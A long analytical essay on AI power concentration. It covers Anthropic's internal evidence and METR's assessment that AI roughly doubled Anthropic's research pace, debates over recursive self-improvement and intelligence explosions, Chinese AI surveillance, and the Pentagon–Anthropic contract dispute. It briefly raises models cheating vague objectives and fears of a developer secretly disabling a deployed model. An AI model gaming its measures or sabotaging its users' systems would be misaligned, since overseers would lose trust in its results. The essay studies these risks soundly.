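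The events of June show another weakness of a single point of control. One government order on a Friday evening led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from all its customers and Mythos 5 from the organisations using it to protect critical software. Anthropic's other models stayed available, which limited the disruption.

Kapoor and Narayanan call government action extraordinary to the extent that it is precautionary, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal democratic procedure. The order, issued three weeks after their essay, meets all three criteria because it responded to a possible misuse, burdened a developer and its customers, and relied on national security powers. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complains that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. Anthropic does want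 the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, which in cybersecurity would mean AI-assisted testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, and rewards for experts who report flaws, not only in technology companies' products. As a precedent, they cite automated tools that have for years found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone, including attackers, could download these tools, but defenders gained more because they had better access to their own systems. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* makes a similar case for open models, arguing that they give defenders the same kind of abilities that attackers can get. Hugging Face has an interest in this argument because it hosts those models.

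The main reply is that open release also arms attackers. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Nathan Lambert, who opposes restrictions on open models, describes the fear that if an open-weight model as strong as Mythos appeared before the world's computer systems were ready, many groups could use it to attack them. He thinks policies based on this fear could themselves weaken security. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls the growth of such cyber abilities a national security risk that needs urgent action.

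The precedent of free testing tools is weaker for organisations without security staff. A large software company can run a new tool on all its code within days, while a school or a small hospital may have nobody to run it or install the fixes. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that such places face real danger and that earlier transitions were painful. They recall that 15-year-olds could bring down major websites in the early years of the internet.

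Restricting access works only while other developers cooperate or lag behind. Just Security points out that safeguards must cover every model with dangerous abilities, including open Chinese models, or attackers can use one without them. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned in June that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, infers from the warning that the agencies no longer think such abilities can be kept from attackers.

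The two strategies can still work together, because restricting access gives defenders time to build resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan call Glasswing "important but insufficient" and accept that limiting access may help in the short term. But resilience needs money and cooperation from legislatures, agencies, hospitals and many others, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government has been poor at organising this. The Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget, according to the Stimson Center. If defenders do little in the months they gain, officials will have more reason to extend the restrictions.

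Cybersecurity may be the easiest case for giving defenders early access, because the same search for software flaws that helps an attacker shows a defender what to fix. Just Security warns that other dangers may need different responses. In biology, Kapoor and Narayanan would screen orders for synthetic biology products and track dangerous materials, since an attacker still needs supplies, equipment and practical skill. Those measures would help whether or not AI was involved. But nobody can patch a new disease as a company patches a browser, so the argument for keeping some biological abilities restricted is stronger, even if it leaves Anthropic choosing which scientists may use them.

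## AI research carried out by AI inside the labs

When Anthropic restricts a model, its own researchers can still use it to build the next one. How much that matters depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, which both camps treat as the decisive question. If the speedup is small, rivals will keep copying one another and leads will stay at a few months. But a small lead could grow until nobody can catch up if the speedup is large and each better model makes the next one arrive sooner.

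In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and could set off an "intelligence explosion". Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* counts everything from people doing almost all AI research to AI doing most of it as recursive self-improvement. By that broad definition the process has already begun, and the dispute is about how fast it will go.

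### Two labs four months apart

Simple arithmetic shows when a lead would grow. Suppose one unit of capability is about a month of progress at the old pace, and the leader starts four units ahead of a follower.

| Assumption | Gap at the start | Gap after one year | Gap after two years | Follower's lag after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both labs work at twice the old pace | 4 units | 4 units | 4 units | 2 months |
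| Each lab's pace rises in proportion to its own capability | 4 units | 8 units | 16 units | 4 months |
| Only the leader's pace rises, and the follower keeps to the old one | 4 units | 11.4 units | 38.2 units | 11.7 months |

If AI doubles both labs' pace, the follower catches up with the leader's old position sooner, in two months instead of four.

For the middle row, suppose that each lab's capability doubles every 12 months, so that after *t* months it is *C* × 2<sup>*t*/12</sup>, where *C* is 19.4 for the leader and 15.4 for the follower. The follower then reaches each level of capability about four months after the leader. This lag stays constant, but the gap in capability doubles every year because both labs gain more capability in each successive four-month period.

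Self-improvement alone therefore doesn't let a leader pull away from its followers. The leader also has to get more out of AI than they do, as in the last row. It might, because it can use its best model before anyone else and keep its methods secret. Followers can reduce that advantage by buying access to the leader's public models, hiring its staff or running more chips. The middle row also shows why it is only mildly reassuring that the lag of open models, measured in months, has stayed fairly steady.

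### What Anthropic measured

Most of the detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic. *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark for the company's Anthropic Institute, uses internal data up to May 2026. By then Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

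Favaro and Clark concede that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures quantity. The GitHub research that Narayanan and Kapoor cite had shown a similar gap between code written and software released. Code review also became a bottleneck at Anthropic, because people could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it.

In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let people produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, explains that a real fourfold speed-up would mean Anthropic valued AI as much as having all its technical staff do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood considered that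 very unlikely. METR (2026) had similar doubts about an earlier Anthropic staff survey, and criticised its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

Tests of research ability are more informative than staff opinions. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so the comparison between models is more meaningful than the 52-fold figure alone.

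In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Anthropic scored the work by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two people closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

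Choosing what to try next is harder to automate. In early 2026, Claude could often suggest a better next step when a researcher had chosen badly, but seldom when the researcher had chosen well. Favaro and Clark looked at 129 moments when an Anthropic researcher had taken an unproductive detour. They showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked for a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen better. It preferred Opus 4.5's choice 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%. These figures overstate the models' overall advantage because the sample includes only human mistakes. On 127 other occasions, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred a model's suggestion only about 20% of the time.

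Later figures suggest that AI's role grew quickly over the summer. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites a September report in which Anthropic said that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the top tenth of researchers by AI use increased their daily use of coding agents from about $1,000 at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August.

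### METR's assessment

These are all companies' accounts of themselves. On 5 November METR published an outside assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and their combined time was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models.

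METR compared Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with its progress between March 2024 and that date. It used AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and placed unreleased models on the timeline by the day when most employees could use them. The results depend heavily on the choice of method:

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
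| Alternative ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, including evidence it could not publish | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the METR team was not unanimous about the overall judgement. That judgement also covers only well-specified tasks, whose results a program or a person can grade.

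METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. But it thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life".

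Outsiders cannot check the central judgement because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

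Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calls the report "commissioned by Anthropic" and notes that the company was about to sell shares to the public. METR says it took no payment and alone controlled the methods and conclusions, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. "Commissioned" is misleading if it suggests that Anthropic bought the result. Still, Anthropic decided what METR could see and publish, and midway through the work Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its own compute between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises the redactions. It also disclosed that one member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic.

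METR's assessment is more credible because some of its findings were unwelcome to Anthropic. In August the company had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

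The true acceleration is probably well above the 1.15 to 1.3 times that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected for 2026. It is harder to tell from public evidence whether it is closer to 1.4 or 1.9 times, and the difference matters a great deal for whether Anthropic is gaining on its rivals.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks a doubling of progress implies a much larger change in how fast researchers work. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) treats capability as the product of training compute and better methods. If each used to supply half of progress and compute keeps growing as before, doubling the total requires methods to improve three times as fast, since 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. If methods used to supply two-thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times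 as fast. Cotra settles on a range of two to three times as fast.

Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Doubling or tripling that rate would then take four to nine times as much labour. Because researchers find the easiest ideas first, she raises her estimate to about ten times. This roughly matches informal polls in which Anthropic staff said their best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated those polls, which used emoji reactions on the office messaging system, as very loose evidence.

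Cotra finds this alarming because a further improvement in AI could multiply researchers' speed again. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the diffusion camp can draw an argument from the same arithmetic. If compute and methods used to contribute equally, going from twice the old pace to four times would require methods to improve seven times as fast as they originally did, and labour to rise to 49 times its original level, up from nine. AI labour may well grow that fast, since a laboratory can run more copies of a better model. But those copies need chips, which the laboratory also needs for training and for its customers.

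### Mathematics as a preview

In 2024 AI models could barely solve school competition problems. By autumn 2026 AI systems were solving hundreds of important problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, including some that leading researchers had worked on for decades. OpenAI's AI took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

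Several of the results came from models that the public could not yet use, so they show more directly than any product ranking that laboratories have abilities their customers lack. The evidence is also unusually solid, because a proof is either right or wrong, whereas a company can tune a model to a benchmark. Patel complains that the companies treat such discoveries as side projects to publicise their next releases.

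They are weaker evidence about research as a whole. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little sign that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts the distinction but thinks it matters less for AI research than for mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand and often value a conjecture for the theory it may lead to. AI companies mainly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or a model better, and they can find out by trying it. The strengths AI has shown in mathematics, persistence and wide knowledge of neighbouring fields, may be enough for that kind of work.

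Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, published in 2017. He cites AI researcher Sholto Douglas's view that somebody could have invented it two years earlier, because many of the ideas were already available. A system that tirelessly combines known ideas might find such a design sooner. Favaro and Clark similarly say that breakthroughs like the transformer come years apart and that most progress in between is incremental.

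### What Patel's forecast would do to a lead

Patel, a podcaster who interviews many leading AI researchers, is a useful witness because he used to be more sceptical. For a year and a half he argued that current models are held back by their poor ability to learn on the job, and earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. The mathematics results and the evidence from the laboratories changed his mind. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

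He expects automated research to produce as much progress in one year as took place in the roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6. A four-month lead would then equal two years of progress at the old pace. A company with that lead would be in a position like having GPT-6 while its rivals had something like o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which came out about two years earlier.

The centralization camp fears that even if followers reached the same capabilities four months later, the leader would have had those four months to design chips, find software flaws, win contracts or advise a government with systems nobody else could match. If it used the time to get more compute, its rivals might never catch up.

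Outsiders would also find such a lead hard to see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models could see one jump, at Mythos, in an otherwise unchanged trend. The sustained acceleration appears only after adding the internal models. He also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's estimate that the companies run their AIs with roughly 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users do, and so can do much more with the same model.

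### Delegation is not progress

In a September 2026 note on Substack, Narayanan answered such claims by arguing that delegating tasks to AI is not the same as making faster progress. The distinction applies to much of the companies' evidence. A laboratory could let Claude lead 26% of its projects, or spend seven times as much on coding agents, without producing a better model any sooner. Staff may be delegating work that wasn't holding up progress, or starting projects that nobody would otherwise have pursued. Favaro and Clark report that Anthropic now has far more new ideas and tools than it can pursue.

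METR's assessment is a partial answer to this objection, because METR measured how fast the models improved, not how much work people delegated. It also partly supports Narayanan, since researchers who felt 12 times faster worked at a company whose models were improving about twice as fast. Because METR counted only well-specified tasks, a faster rise in benchmark scores might overstate progress on the messier work that most people do.

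Ramez Naam, a futurist who foresaw the steep fall in the cost of solar power, is also sceptical of recursive self-improvement. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), published in September before METR's findings, he argues that an explosion is not imminent. Earlier that year, Naam had questioned whether Anthropic's scores for Mythos Preview were comparable with Epoch's public ones, and used a Claude Opus model to convert between the two scales. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos jump, mentions his calculation and adds that Mythos may have done well because Anthropic had trained a larger model with more compute, in which case the pace might drop back afterwards.

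METR's later evidence counts against that explanation, since it covers several newer models and rules out faster growth in training compute. The doubt about Anthropic's internal scores is better supported. METR warns that the company's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included.

In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) accepts that AI is improving AI but denies that this leads to a fast take-off. In engineering, a lossy process loses something at each step. AI can keep improving AI without accelerating if each gain is smaller than the last. For example, if the first round of AI-assisted research improves a model by 10 points and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total approaches 20. In general, if the first gain is *g* and each later gain is a fraction *r*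 of the one before, the total approaches *g*/(1 − *r*). Improvement accelerates only if *r* is greater than 1.

Nobody has measured *r*. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version. Readers lose more from this than from the redaction of any single score, because the two camps disagree most about whether the gains will fade.

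On the structure of the industry, Lambert is closer to the centralization camp. He wrote in March that "two, maybe three" laboratories, with access to the best models and the resources to build the next ones, were consolidating into an oligopoly. In *Where I stand on RSI* (2026), he adds that only a few organisations, OpenAI and Anthropic in particular, use thousands of AI agents at once to improve their own work. He also thinks the competitive culture of San Francisco amplifies every alarm. His position implies that power over AI can become concentrated without an intelligence explosion, because few companies can afford to take part.

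Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, sees deployment as the bottleneck, as Narayanan and Kapoor do. Favaro and Clark agree to a surprising extent. They write that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use any sooner, or make elections happen earlier than a constitution allows, and that bottlenecks would still limit the pace of change for most people even if the laboratory ran "at the speed of compute".

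Slow deployment does not slow a lab's own research, except by limiting the customer revenue that pays for compute. A lab's lead could therefore grow while very little changed elsewhere. In most fields, slow deployment would limit the leading lab's power again once the lab tried to use its advantage in the outside world.

### Patel's replies

Patel (2026) answered his critics in a November video, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. One reader who used AI at work every day said he saw nothing like the progress Patel described. Patel agreed that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but cannot edit his videos. But he claimed that narrow skill at AI research would produce models that are better at everything, just as GPT-6 is better than GPT-3 at nearly every task.

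Cindy Wu raised the harder objection that somebody must define what counts as better before an AI system can be improved automatically. Wu thinks that turning vague goals into measures a model cannot cheat is most of the work. Patel replied that good measures already exist. Developers can test how well a model trained on text predicts passages it has not seen. They could also test how quickly a model masters a new video game, or whether one trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He added that learning methods tend to be general. Researchers designed the transformer for translation, but it also works well on images.

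Wu had also said that progress depends on data, which Patel assumed AI would supply. Patel responded by funding a study by Jerry Han, a Princeton student. Han compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data contributed more than better designs to progress in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. The data improved mainly through better filtering and the use of artificial data. Patel stresses that ordinary machine-learning researchers do this work without being experts in law or medicine, so an AI that can replace those researchers could do it too.

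The reply is fairly strong for pre-training, where the measure is clear and hard to cheat. It is less convincing for the long, open-ended tasks that companies now want agents to do, because an agent that scores well on a video game may not manage a project well. Developers would need to build realistic tasks and define a good result for each, and they may need help from people in each field.

### One leader, or several accelerating together

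If Anthropic alone had sped up, its lead should be growing. The lead would also grow if its rivals had sped up by less. For example, if they all once improved equally fast, and Anthropic now works at 1.9 times the old pace and its rivals at 1.4 times, Anthropic would gain the equivalent of six months of progress at the old pace on them every year. METR offers two explanations for the difference between the figures, neither of which requires Anthropic to be pulling away. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

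No company pulled far ahead in the autumn's public rankings either. Anthropic and Google took turns in first place, though the rankings cover only released models. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem suggests that it, like Anthropic, had powerful unreleased systems.

Anthropic may also have been catching up. METR notes that the company progressed relatively slowly for a time before late 2025, which would make its later progress look faster. Todd describes a similar problem with revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The combined revenue of the leading companies, not counting Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster simply because Anthropic made up more of it. Todd wrote this in the spring,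 before METR's assessment, and left open whether the field as a whole was accelerating.

Anthropic's comments on a pause suggest that its rivals are close behind. Favaro and Clark say that one laboratory stopping alone would "change who the front-runner is" but accomplish little else. They would like the industry to be able to slow down together, provided each developer could verify that the others had slowed too. They also warn that anyone who continued in secret could take the lead.

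The record up to December 2026 fits two or three companies speeding up together better than one company pulling ahead of the rest. It is less clear whether those companies are jointly leaving everyone else behind, because METR's figures for unreleased models cover only Anthropic. Anthropic's reason for the redactions, that the missing evidence could help other developers accelerate, suggests a wider gap. If the reason is correct, part of Anthropic's speed comes from knowledge that other developers lack and that it intends to keep to itself.

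## State power: surveillance in China and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments can ban AI models, regulate them or become their biggest customers, however fast companies improve them. This raises the separate questions of whether AI gives states more power over their citizens and whether states or AI companies have the upper hand. Complete government control of AI suppliers would keep the companies in check, but it may also make the government more dangerous to its own people.

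The most careful early evidence about state power over citizens comes from Chinese police purchases of facial recognition. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the clearest test of strength between a state and an AI company.

### How protest led to facial recognition

In the economics paper *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked whether Chinese police respond to unrest by buying AI, and whether the AI then prevents further unrest. They collected 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from news reports, and assigned each to a prefecture, the level of government below the province. They also took nearly 3 million contracts from a government procurement database and matched them with 7,837 Chinese companies that make facial-recognition software. Police and other security bodies had awarded these companies about 28,000 contracts. In one contract,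 a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system covering at least 30 million people.

Police bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of its usual variation), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. That is roughly 0.7 extra contracts for 18 extra incidents, compared with an average of 1.7 contracts per prefecture each quarter.

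This pattern alone would not prove that unrest caused the purchases, because fast-growing cities might have both more protests and bigger technology budgets. Beraja and colleagues isolated the unrest that depended on the weather. A thunderstorm can keep people at home on a day when others elsewhere in China are protesting, but it is unlikely to affect a police force's technology plans in any other way. They used an algorithm to choose the combinations of 18 weather measures that best predicted local unrest when there were protests elsewhere. Unrest predicted this way also led to more purchases, and the effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. Weather did not predict purchases when there was no unrest elsewhere, which makes it less likely that storms affected police budgets directly.

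Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. This directly, though modestly, supports the centralization camp's fear that AI will let rulers act with the cooperation of fewer people.

### Whether the software prevented unrest

Comparing places with more and less AI would be misleading, because police bought most where unrest was worst. Beraja and colleagues instead asked whether weather that usually encourages unrest had less effect where the police already had more AI. Leaving out a tiny direct effect of the AI, their basic result is:

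change in unrest = (0.92 − 0.23 × *S*) × *W*

Here *W* is how favourable the weather is to unrest, and *S* is how far the police's accumulated AI purchases are above average. Unrest, *W* and *S* are all measured in standard deviations. In a prefecture with average purchases (*S* = 0), weather one standard deviation more favourable raises unrest by 0.92. Where *S* = 1, the same change in weather raises unrest by 0.69, a quarter less. Where police had bought both AI and cameras, the weather's effect was reduced by about half. Cameras alone made no clear difference, presumably because people still had to watch the footage.

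Several checks support the result. Facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies did not reduce unrest, so the explanation is probably not that well-run or technologically advanced cities are calmer. The effect of the weather also did not depend on how much unrest a place had seen before.

The result is still less certain than the finding about purchases. The weather was random, but the amount of AI was not, and prefectures that bought a lot of it may have tightened control in other ways. In the simplest version of the analysis, the effect is only weakly distinguishable from zero, although it becomes clearer with more control variables. The data also count incidents that reached the news. A fall in that count may mean that police frightened people or detained them in advance, and does not show that anyone was less angry. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI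 is the main reason for China's political stability.

### What the police did for the AI industry

The paper's title refers to a loop in which AI strengthens an autocratic government and the government's purchases strengthen the AI industry. To test the second half of the loop, Beraja and colleagues followed companies before and after their first security contract in a prefecture with above-average unrest. Within two years these companies had produced about 10 more software products, an increase of 49%. Some of this software was for commercial customers. The companies were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies whose first contract, in a similar place, was with another kind of public body. Beraja and colleagues suggest that police data and steady income both help.

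A count of software products is a crude measure of innovation, and most of these were new applications, not breakthroughs. But the finding is some evidence against the view that autocracies stifle their own technology industries.

The Chinese case also complicates two of the diffusion camp's arguments. China's facial-recognition industry had thousands of competing companies, more than 1,000 of which won security contracts. The capability was widely spread, but this gave citizens no protection because the companies were competing to serve the police. Adoption was also fast. Police forces signed contracts within three months of a protest and had changed their hiring a year later, whereas factories took decades to reorganise around electricity. An organisation with an urgent purpose and a single chain of command can apparently adopt AI much faster than the average firm.

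### Surveillance of what people write

The study covers a period before large language models, and these models can replace a different kind of labour. Cameras watch streets, but someone has to read posts, messages and reports. Several cases from 2025 show officials or their suppliers trying to automate that reading:

- In February OpenAI reported closing accounts, probably based in China, whose users were debugging a program with ChatGPT. The users claimed that it searched foreign social media for calls to protest and sent reports to the Chinese authorities. OpenAI's investigators thought it ran on Meta's Llama.
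- In March the news site TechCrunch described a leaked collection of 133,000 examples for teaching a language model to find politically sensitive posts, including complaints about rural poverty and corrupt police.
- In October OpenAI described a user, apparently linked to a Chinese government body, who wanted help planning a system to compare travel bookings with police records and give warning of journeys by Uyghurs.

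These cases show intention and some use, but not how much dissent the tools prevented. The leaked collection could also have had several owners. The Llama case shows that security services can get open weights as easily as startups can.

Democracies buy similar tools. In 2025 ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency, agreed to pay the software company Palantir about $30 million for a system to help it find people to deport. That year its agents also began using a phone app that identifies people by scanning their faces. Unlike people in China, Americans can sue, publish the contracts and vote for different leaders. Whether those protections are enough depends partly on whether the law covers what AI makes possible.

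Narayanan and Kapoor list enabling authoritarianism among AI's serious risks. They expect most of the economy to adopt AI slowly, but this does not commit them to expecting slow adoption in a police state. They differ from the centralization camp mainly in how much they trust institutions to resist, which the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic tested.

### Two limits in a military contract

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed work on foreign intelligence and offensive hacking. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines would kill without a person making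 the decision.

These limits existed only in the contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do or technically prevent a forbidden use. The Pentagon had not treated the limits as a danger. While they were in force, it had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

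In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill on its own and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do for surveillance. For example, an agency can lawfully obtain many scattered records about a person, but until recently it lacked the staff to combine them for everyone. Amodei also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

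Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, objected that no supplier should have a veto over the military. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends that view for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government or refuse its business, but argues that it should not control lawful uses of an essential military tool. This concern is reasonable, because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive, and a commander needs to know in advance what equipment will do.

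The Pentagon gave the example of an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Media reports linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Pentagon took the question as a sign that Anthropic might stop its software from working. Amodei told officials that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation, and the court record contains no attempt to stop it.

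### The government's orders

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms. If Anthropic refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to make it provide Claude without the limits. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude endangers national security and the second that national security depends on it.

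Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies that depended on it six months to make the transition. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have covered Amazon and Google, which rent Anthropic much of its computing power.

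Agencies obeyed quickly. That same Friday the General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform, and the federal personnel office blocked Claude. The Treasury, the State Department, the health department and several others followed within about a week. The Pentagon gave its units 180 days to remove Claude. A central office can switch off access to a cloud service in an afternoon, even though organisations may take years to work AI into what they do.

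The government still seemed to want Anthropic's product. On 4 March Anthropic received formal notice that it was a supply chain risk. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the Pentagon's case against the company, emailed Amodei about new contract language and said they were "very close". In April, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, White House officials discussed working with the company on it, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it.

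### What the other companies did

Hegseth had told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Elon Musk's xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work days earlier. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the break with Anthropic. Sam Altman said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called its protections "safety theater".

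The two companies may have wanted similar things and disagreed about who would decide. A contract that bans surveillance only where the law already forbids it lets the government decide everything the law does not mention. The Pentagon would not accept Anthropic's terms because they would have forbidden some uses that might be legal.

Competition therefore worked against the limits. The rivalry that the diffusion camp values makes it harder for a company to refuse an army a use it thinks dangerous. An agreement among all the leading developers would have been much harder to break, but it would also have given a few executives joint control over what an elected government could do.

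Many people in the industry publicly supported Anthropic even though their employers had not adopted its terms. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from employees of OpenAI and Google acting in their personal capacities, four technology trade associations, retired military officers, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians. Dean Ball, who later criticised Anthropic's hidden limits on AI research, also joined a supporting brief.

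### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had labelled Anthropic a risk under two different laws, and challenges to each label went to a different court. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco heard one case. A panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the other and rejected Anthropic's challenge by two votes to one.

| | Lin, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
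| Law | Section 3252, a military procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Set aside this label, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | Left the label under the 2018 law in place |

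Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech and its right to be heard before being punished. The Pentagon's only written case was a four-page memo that Michael finished after Trump and Hegseth had announced their measures. In it, he warned that Anthropic could secretly alter or disable Claude during a war. Anthropic showed that it had no access to models once the military had installed them, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings people cannot read. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could still choose any supplier it liked.

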